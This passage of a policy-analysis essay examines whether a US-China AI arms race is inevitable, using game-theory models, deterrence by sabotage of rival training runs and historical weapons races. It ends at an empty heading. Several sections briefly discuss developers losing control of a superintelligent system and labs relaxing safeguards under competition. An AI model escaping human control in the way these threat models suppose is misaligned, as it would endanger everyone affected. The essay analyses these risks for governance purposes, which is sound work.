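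Lawmakers heard much the same argument at the 2023–2024 Oversight of AI hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of those hearings, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurrent belief that American companies do necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. These studies are good evidence that the argument is common and convenient, but they can't show how Congress would have acted without it, because lawmakers who cite China may also have other reasons for opposing a rule.

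### How talk of a race could bring one about

Critics of the race framing worry most that it will be self-fulfilling. The result would be a security dilemma that could start with a mistaken belief. Officials or companies would say that a rival is racing, and their government would respond by spending money or restricting exports. The rival would adapt to these measures, and the first government would treat the adaptation as proof that the rival had been racing all along and act again.

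Liu and Widder describe such a loop in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), using the response to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. They compared what the US government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, Reddit users and users of the Chinese discussion site Zhihu said about DeepSeek in the months after the release. They followed three themes: national sovereignty, the scale of computing and the openness of models.

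The case fits the loop fairly well. American officials feared a Chinese lead when they imposed the chip controls of October 2022. One of the people behind the controls, Jason Matheny, had worked at Schmidt's commission, according to Transformer. DeepSeek then trained R1 on the H800, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese developers more generally responded with better software and with models that needed less computing power.

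Both governments then took DeepSeek's R1 model as confirmation of their existing views. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. A House committee accused Nvidia of evading export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. A Xinhuanet article said that DeepSeek had proved that export controls could not hold China back, and that sanctions only forced Chinese firms to innovate. R1 had needed far less computing power than people assumed its American rivals used, yet Liu and Widder found that both governments still believed in scaling up AI. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres.

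The facts about R1 did not force anyone to see it as part of a race, and the public in both countries often saw it differently. Reddit users linked the chip to Nvidia's share price, which had fallen on 27 January, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Engineers on Zhihu cheered R1 but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software.

The evidence for the loop is uneven. Officials clearly cited R1 as proof, but it is much harder to show that American talk changed China's aims. Chinese developers had to economise because the chip controls left them with fewer chips, so the talk mattered only if it helped to produce the controls. China's 2017 plan also came five years before those controls. It alarmed many Americans, but it was itself a reaction to the strategies of developed countries. Each government can therefore trace the start of the race to something the other did.

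Rhodium Group, a research firm, sees a "snowball effect" already under way, while Rendall and colleagues see only a risk of one. Rhodium also warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan. The essays collected by Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* make a related argument. As Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises them, the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

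The loop could also work through arguments inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. She recalls a Chinese participant at a meeting there saying that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. That is one person's account, but researchers could look for Chinese officials who reject a safety measure and cite American ambitions as the reason. A state AGI programme that Beijing justified in the same way would be even stronger evidence.

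### Interested speakers can be right

Many of the people who call the race unavoidable make money from it. Ferguson discloses his investments at the end of his essay, and Transformer documents the other financial interests described below.

| Speaker | Claim or demand | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Wanted billions in government funding |
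| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook (now Meta) | Told senators in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | Told a House panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | "We have to dominate and set the rule of law" | Government contracts worth up to $10 billion |
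| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy | Runs a fund of over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres |
| Charles Ferguson | Calls arms-control proposals unwise and unlikely to succeed | Holds stakes in six AI funds and in Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple |

An official who dealt with Altman later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch". These interests don't make the claims false, just as a flood warning can be true even if it comes from a company that sells flood barriers. But they do affect how strong the claims are as evidence. If Palantir would call AI weapons unavoidable whether or not they were, its saying so shouldn't change anyone's opinion.

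The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, previously made a $30 million grant to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded CSET and RAND, research organisations that helped to shape Biden's policy on China. Chinese state media change their tone when it suits them. In 2025, Xinhua celebrated R1 as putting China ahead. In September 2026, during the American debate about slowing down, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quoted experts who urged the United States to drop its winner-takes-all thinking, an argument that a country that is behind has an obvious reason to make.

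Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Ferguson owns Nvidia shares but complains that American and European firms have subverted export controls on China, so his investments are less likely to explain his opinions. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown that could cost his company money. He still thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

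Companies that share a premise about China recommend different policies, each in line with its own interests. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which would like to sell chips to China, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". These interests may well be shaping the recommendations, but the shared premise could still be true.

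China's actions are the best evidence of whether it is racing to AGI. A state in such a race would probably centralise computing power, impose secrecy and spend on something like the American scale. The Transformer article reports no concerted move to centralise computing. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and its share offering, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. On present evidence, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI but the state has not organised a race for it, which weakens Aschenbrenner's argument and the case for a Manhattan Project.

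Karp's claim about weapons holds up better, because the PLA's procurement notices show that it wants AI in every domain of war, and that evidence doesn't depend on Palantir's sales. The notices can't show whether China would still build such weapons if the United States offered to limit its own and accept inspections.

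## Whether rivalry leaves states no choice

The argument that rivalry leaves states no choice takes most of its premises from realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by their need to survive. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states therefore compete out of "the necessity of safeguarding national interests", even if they have no wish to dominate anyone. Governments also cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and software is hard to inspect. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders find hard to assess.

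These premises explain why a state cannot rely on its rival's promise to hold back, but they do not show that the rival would want to break it. To show that, the argument must also assume that a state does better by racing, whatever the other side does. Whether this is true depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states each decide once, simultaneously, whether to race for an advance in AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because both have spent resources on a contest that leaves neither ahead. *Against racing to AGI* uses almost the same numbers to present the case for racing, which it then argues against.

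With these payoffs, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. If military AI has this structure, the inevitability claim holds, at least for two states that choose only once.

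The payoffs so far leave out the risk that the race causes a disaster for both states, such as an accidental war or an AI system that nobody controls. Let p be the probability of such a disaster when at least one state races, and L the loss to each state. If either state races, each state's payoff therefore falls by the expected loss, pL. The table gives a state's payoffs when L is 20.

| What happens | No shared disaster | p = 2% (pL = 0.4) | p = 10% (pL = 2) |
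|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

At a 2% chance of disaster, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma remains. At 10%, racing alone brings 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because 0 is better than −1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither state gains by changing course alone. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for a hare if they doubt each other. Some writers call it a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when pL equals 1, which here means a 5% chance of disaster.

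How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the chance of disaster. A state that holds back loses 1 whatever its rival does, and it prevents the shared loss only if the rival holds back too. If r is the chance that the rival holds back, p the chance of disaster and L the size of the shared loss, restraint is the better choice when r × pL is greater than 1. With a 10% chance of disaster, a state needs to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. With a 6% chance, it needs to be more than 83% sure.

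The more a state fears losing, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If falling behind meant subjugation, the payoff for it might be −5 instead of 1. At a 10% chance of disaster, a state would then have to be about 88% sure of its rival's restraint. People who call the race unavoidable are right that this fear matters, because it makes restraint fragile. But it doesn't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the switch between the two games would still come at pL = 1.

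*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. In its model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post responds to a writer who thought that only a risk "well north of 50%" could make states hold back. That would be true only if leaders valued victory more than they feared catastrophe. A commenter replied that some might, for instance if they hoped superintelligence would save them from ageing. This disagreement is about what leaders want, so the model can't settle it.

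Whether rivalry forces a race also depends on how much accelerating improves a country's chances of winning. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the first country to reach AGI a payoff of A and the second a payoff of B. If one country accelerates alone, the slower one still has a chance x, below 0.5, of arriving first. Any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by c. They are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and a rival's acceleration cuts the slower country's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. Accelerating alone then gains a country 20, before subtracting the shared loss. A shared loss of 10 is too small to make mutual restraint stable, but a loss of 30 is enough. If accelerating hardly changes who wins, even a small shared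 loss makes restraint stable.

All these games simplify a great deal by assuming two identical states that choose at the same time and agree about the size of the danger. Abraham and colleagues list most of these limits themselves, including that the games ignore what the second country might gain by learning from the first. The assumption that the states agree about the danger may be the least realistic. If one government puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the other at 10%, the first races regardless, and the second, knowing this, races too. The example above also assumes the same risk whether one state races or both do, which could overstate the pressure to race. If a second racer made disaster much more likely, a state might do better to stay out even while its rival raced.

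### When the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the strongest formal argument for inevitability. It treats AGI as an investment of uncertain value that two players must each decide when to deploy. In ordinary business, the danger of an expensive failure is a reason to wait. But if a failure would ruin both players, letting the rival go first offers no protection. Because the danger is the same whoever goes first, its size does not affect when either player deploys.

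The same is true in the two-state game. Against a rival that races, a state gets 2 − pL by racing and 1 − pL by holding back, so racing leaves it 1 better off whatever the value of pL.

The result is what Tan calls the "suicide region", a phrase that also appears in the Lowy Institute article. A greater danger raises the value AGI must have to be worth the risk of deploying, but it doesn't change the value at which each player rushes to deploy before the other. Between those two values, both players are willing to deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good, and this range widens as the possible disaster gets bigger. Tan also doubts that smaller accidents would slow anyone down, since the prize for winning would be unchanged.

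All this follows only if the rival will deploy anyway. Tan takes the opponent's acceleration as the default, and acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues instead look at the decision before a race begins. He also assumes that the second player to reach AGI gets almost nothing. He therefore explains why a race to AGI would be hard to stop, but not why one has to start. This difference matters in practice because there is little sign that the Chinese state has begun such a race.

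Tan proposes two ways out, which are to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage or to share the prize with the loser. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that these remedies require someone with the power to enforce them, and no world government exists. It instead proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to pay for faster safety research. But states that don't trust each other to slow down may not trust each other with a common fund either.

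### How much safety a race costs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that are already racing to build the first powerful AI and can choose only how careful to be. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, so a level of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

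The risk also depends on two other numbers, μ and enmity (e). A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
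|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have someone close behind. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

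Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's skill. The leading team then lowers its safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a narrow lead means little safety. A government that regularly assesses its rivals' progress, as the American AI Action Plan orders, might learn that it is comfortably ahead and take more care, or that it isn't and cut corners. Less hostility helps in either case. Halving the enmity between two teams that know each other's skill reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

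This offers some support to Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. But only the lead over the closest competitor matters. If the race to AGI is mainly between American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke believe, a lead over China doesn't give any of them much time for safety work.

Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives evidence that companies behave in roughly this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors relax theirs. In 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas in 2023 companies sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. His evidence concerns companies, though, and a defence ministry with no product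 to launch may not feel the same pressure.

Abraham and colleagues point out that the older model leaves out the incentives to invest in the first place. We can therefore use it to study the harm a race might do, but not to determine whether states have to join one.

### Racing as self-defeat

The case for racing depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about surviving. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

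The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence could neutralise nuclear deterrents, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. The United States could race without this risk only in unlikely circumstances. Its rivals might not attack if they didn't grasp what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing either. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. China might hold off if it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that no time was left for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because rivals can keep pace by stealing the research and have more reason to attack if they can't steal it.

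Even if no rival attacked the project, its developers could lose control of the AI. The winner's AI would have to improve very suddenly to leave rivals no time to catch up, and such a sudden improvement would give engineers the least chance to learn how to control it. If the system could be controlled, the few people in charge of it could still destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, because they would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

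Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and can cooperate even if verification is imperfect. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing only 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. This threshold is much lower than the 50% or 88% in the examples above, entirely because of the payoffs chosen. Katzke and Futerman also assume that the loser of a race would be at the winner's mercy, which raises the trust a state needs to hold back, and that racing risks war and loss of control, which lowers it.

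They also concede that a state that cares only about survival could still build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders put the risk of losing control of it at 10%, but think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. They will then judge it safer to go ahead. Reliable inspections could change that decision by lowering the 20% estimate.

The three dangers Rendall and colleagues describe are defeat, war and loss of control. They rely less on a deliberate attack to explain how war might start. Two governments could disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and both could go to war expecting to win. One side might not know that a cyberattack had already crippled its weapons. Taiwan is a likely place for such a mistake because China claims it and it makes much of the world's advanced chips. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the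 two papers are not independent support for each other.

Rendall and colleagues' most practical proposal is to share safety research even with rivals, since no country benefits when another loses control of its AI. Washington similarly shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the two-state game, however, safety research that cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 2% would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, and both states would race and get 1.6 each. This is better than the 0 they get from racing at the higher risk, but worse than the 3 they could get by both holding back. Rendall and colleagues expect sharing to signal that a country wants to avoid a race, which might outweigh this effect. Still, safety research is most clearly useful if the race is going to happen anyway.

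### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the realist premises and conclude that states can show restraint without trusting one another. They think great powers can deter one another from trying to build superintelligence because each could wreck the others' projects. A rival might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and go as far as bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in".

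The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If likely sabotage reduces the payoff of racing alone from 4 to below 3, mutual restraint is stable even when there is no danger of a shared disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names two conditions for this. Each side must be able to see what the other is doing and to damage it if necessary. The paper is optimistic that states can improve both abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to let others see what goes on inside them.

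The idea has several weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Leaders might take the risk if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, but by then it could be too late. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that many attacks would be deniable. A company whose training run fails may not know whether it was sabotaged or made a mistake, and a government that can't identify the attacker can't credibly threaten to retaliate.

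Past cases are not encouraging either. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. To them, this suggests that frightened leaders may consider extreme measures. But neither attack took place, and both countries built the bomb.

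Even if the threats are credible, the result may not be stable. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a one-off game. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best to sabotage the other, so both do. Repeated rounds, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the competition worse. Cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries. The shared loss also makes mutual restraint stable in the simpler game.

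A state can also prepare to come second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make itself resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A state that would suffer less from falling behind has less reason to race out of fear. In the two-state game with a 10% chance of disaster, raising the payoff for falling behind from 1 to 1.5 lowers the trust needed for restraint from 50% to 33%. Unlike sabotage, these preparations give the other side no new reason for alarm, as long as the countermeasures are plainly defensive.

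### The argument for going faster

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. They may therefore assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly did between 1945 and 1962. Faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for instance to work out how an opponent would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect their own economies. If both sides relied on similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

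Her case depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can see roughly how well their rivals' systems perform and how much computing power they use. She admits that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may help one that does not. A race makes that problem worse by giving each side more to hide. Her historical evidence also gives limited support to the case for speed. The Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis both came after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the uncertainty continued after both sides had the technology.

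Brundage argues for the opposite policy in the same collection. He thinks speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners, and he wants safety and security standards that outsiders can verify. He also expected faster progress than Kreps, who put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. He expected computers to do almost all economically valuable screen work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short even without extra acceleration, leaving less time to agree on the openness she wants.

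Openness appears to be good in her argument and bad in the model by Armstrong and colleagues because the two concern different information. In the model, teams learn how close their rivals are, and a team that is only just ahead has a reason to take risks. Her argument is about a state learning that its rival is keeping a promise, which gives it a reason to keep its own. Inspectors would ideally confirm that nobody was training a forbidden system without revealing who could build one fastest. That is difficult because inspecting a data centre provides evidence of both.

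### From superintelligence to ordinary military AI

Most of these arguments assume a disaster that strikes everyone, but the failures of ordinary military AI are usually more local. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle, or software that recommends a bad plan, mainly hurts the force that uses it and any civilians nearby. In the two-state game, only the state that races then bears the expected loss. Racing is still the better choice if that loss is less than 1. If it is more than 1, a state does best to hold back even when its rival races, which is never true of a shared disaster. An army therefore has its own reason to reject unreliable weapons.

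The strength of that reason will vary. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), a study of smaller wars, suggests that the pressure to deploy unsafe AI depends on how much safety measures reduce performance and how strongly armed forces prefer predictable systems. When Hegseth warned in his memo that slowness is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", he was in effect betting that the loss from unreliable AI is small. A government may also underestimate the loss if most of it falls on foreign civilians.

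Among ordinary military uses of AI, nuclear warning and launch systems most resemble the superintelligence models. An accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both sides, so even a tiny probability of one is enough to make mutual restraint stable. This may be why the nuclear powers were willing to promise human control. Drones are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because they offer an immediate advantage and their failures threaten the rival much less. Tan says the "suicide region" could plausibly apply to the race for autonomous weapons too. But that would require a catastrophe for everyone and a prize that only the winner can keep, and it is not obvious that drones involve either.

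Verification is also harder for ordinary systems. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find arms control most promising when inspectors can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one and when the technology is not used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, as long as it needed enormous data centres and nobody had yet put its product to use. AI in general meets neither, so they expect attempts to control all military AI to fail. In the essays by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a solution. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks, that made military systems recognisable. Governments would then have something to inspect, although a state that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark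 out.

In one respect, restraint is easier to sustain with ordinary military AI than with superintelligence, because no single breakthrough ends the competition and states can respond to each other year after year. Abraham and colleagues explain that patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate, provided there is no known last round. A country that broke a limit on autonomous drones might gain an edge briefly, then face an opponent that had built as many. But the threat deters only if the opponent can detect the breach, which is hard when only the software has changed.

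## Whether a technological lead is decisive and how long it lasts

The case for racing is strongest if the winner gains lasting power. In Tan's model of the race to AGI, for example, the second player gets almost nothing. Four cases from the twentieth century show how useful a lead in weapons was and how soon rivals caught up.

### Four earlier leads

HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, was the fastest battleship in the world and the first of her era whose main guns were all of one large size. She made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. Sandhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this eliminated Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. Germany had a ship of the new type in service by October 1909. The British government raised taxes and built faster. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had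 45 such ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26, according to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015). Bönker judges that the race was over almost as soon as it had started, though German naval leaders struggled to admit it.

Britain's lead in design therefore lasted less than three years, while its lead in money and shipyards held until the war and let it blockade Germany. But the battle fleets fought only one major action, the inconclusive Battle of Jutland in 1916, and German submarines endangered British supplies far more than the German battle fleet did. New AI models can likewise make older ones obsolete, including the leader's own. But a thief who has a model's files needs only computers to run it on, whereas copying a battleship took years in a shipyard.

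The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. This is the closest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage, yet the United States gained surprisingly little from it. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 until May 1949. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift. It had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and its leaders did not want another war to preserve their lead. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can show that Stalin planned one.

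Spying helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and their engineers copied it closely. Three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. AI companies are vulnerable to similar theft, and governments could misjudge a rival's timetable just as badly. The main difference is that nobody has a monopoly on AI, since Chinese companies already build capable models, whereas in 1945 no other state was close to a bomb.

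In the late 1950s Americans wrongly believed that they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and US intelligence estimated that it might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite pictures, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, fewer than the United States had. The American build-up continued anyway, reaching 1,000 Minuteman missiles by the end of the decade, and many historians think that Soviet inferiority was one reason Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

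A lead in AI is just as easy to misjudge. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show how good the models inside are, let alone whether an army knows how to use them. Companies release many of their models for anyone to test, which makes those easier to judge than Soviet missiles were in 1960, but secret models are just as hard.

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 had more to do with organisation than with the quality of its tanks. Britain had introduced the tank in 1916, and in May 1940 France had more than 3,000 to Germany's roughly 2,400. Several French models had thicker armour and better guns. But the French army spread many of its tanks among the infantry, and many had no radio. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions and trained them to fight alongside aircraft and motorised infantry. They crossed the Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later,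 and France signed an armistice on 22 June. French mistakes also mattered, above all the decision to send the best troops into Belgium while the main German attack came through the Ardennes.

Two armies with access to similar AI models could end up just as unequal. The comparison with tanks has limits, though, because tanks were a mature technology by 1940 and generals had had 24 years to think about them. AI models change within months, so an army may reorganise around one generation and then find that the next requires a different structure.

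### Who gains from a new technology

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory accounts for much of this pattern. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training and operations to suit it. The cost and the organisational change required together determine how fast an innovation spreads and who benefits. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* covers his main cases.

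| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Small | Major powers at first, then others as the cost fell |
| Aircraft carriers | High | Large | Very few states; most others turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles, or to allies |
| Suicide bombing | Low | Large | Newer groups such as al-Qaeda, but not older ones such as the Provisional IRA |

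The theory also helps explain the Dreadnought case. Germany gained on Britain after a weak start partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace or rebuild.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applies the theory to AI systems built for particular tasks. His example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. British admirals were the best in the world with battleships, so they used the carrier's aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. Horowitz warns that the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI.

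He describes two ways military AI might spread. If the important systems are close to commercial ones, companies will spread them around the world and the first to adopt them will not stay ahead for long. The gaps between the United States and China, and between those two and smaller powers, would then narrow. If the best systems instead come from military research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, rivals will find them harder to copy. The United States and China would both move further ahead of everyone else, and whichever of them failed to adapt would lose more.

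Events since 2018 fit both scenarios in part. Commercial companies make the frontier models, which favours rapid spread, but the cost of training them and the large American lead in computing power favour the richest states. Horowitz's theory is also harder to apply to general models, because he wrote about narrower systems. An army can use the same model for paperwork, with little disruption, and to run swarms of drones, which might threaten its most prestigious jobs.

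If the theory is right, American forces will adopt AI more slowly where it threatens careers and units, and quickly where it doesn't. Project Maven was easy to accept because software that sorts drone video doesn't threaten any pilot's job. The Pentagon declined to fund production of the X-47B, a drone that could land on carriers by itself, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance. The Senate's recent preference for ships and missiles over autonomous weapons fits this pattern, although senators also had doubts about one-time funding.

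The prediction for China is less clear. A rising power with fewer old commitments may find it easier to reorganise, as the American and Japanese navies did with carriers. But Horowitz noted in 2018 that the Chinese navy had worked on carriers for two decades and was only beginning to use them competently. The theory therefore suggests that China has a better chance of overtaking the United States with swarms of cheap drones than with complex operations that require many units to coordinate.

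Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, looks at whole economies over decades. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power mainly by spreading to many industries, and that inventing it or dominating the newest industry matters less. The spread is slow because firms must redesign their work, which requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant researchers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering more widely and became the leading economic power. Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry in the 1980s, but it never overtook the United States, which used computers more widely.

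Such growth can have enormous military effects. According to Paul Scharre's 2021 article, excerpted in CNAS (2021), China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe's share was 62% and China's 6%, which helped make Europe's conquests possible. Because this shift took more than a century, it supports the view that AI could eventually reorder the great powers but gives no reason to expect that a lead of a few months would.

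Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because more of its universities train competent AI engineers and their ties to industry are closer. He thinks China is better at developing new technology than at getting it widely used. China's State Council is trying to correct this weakness with its "AI Plus" policy. If China met the policy's adoption targets with software that made factories and offices more productive, it would have the advantage under Ding's theory, even if American laboratories still had the best models.

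The theory assumes that people are the bottleneck. If AI systems could do the engineers' work of adapting AI to each factory or regiment, AI might spread much faster than electricity did, and the country with the best models would also have an advantage in spreading them. Advocates of a race to superintelligence expect something like this, along with military effects that neither theory covers.

### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

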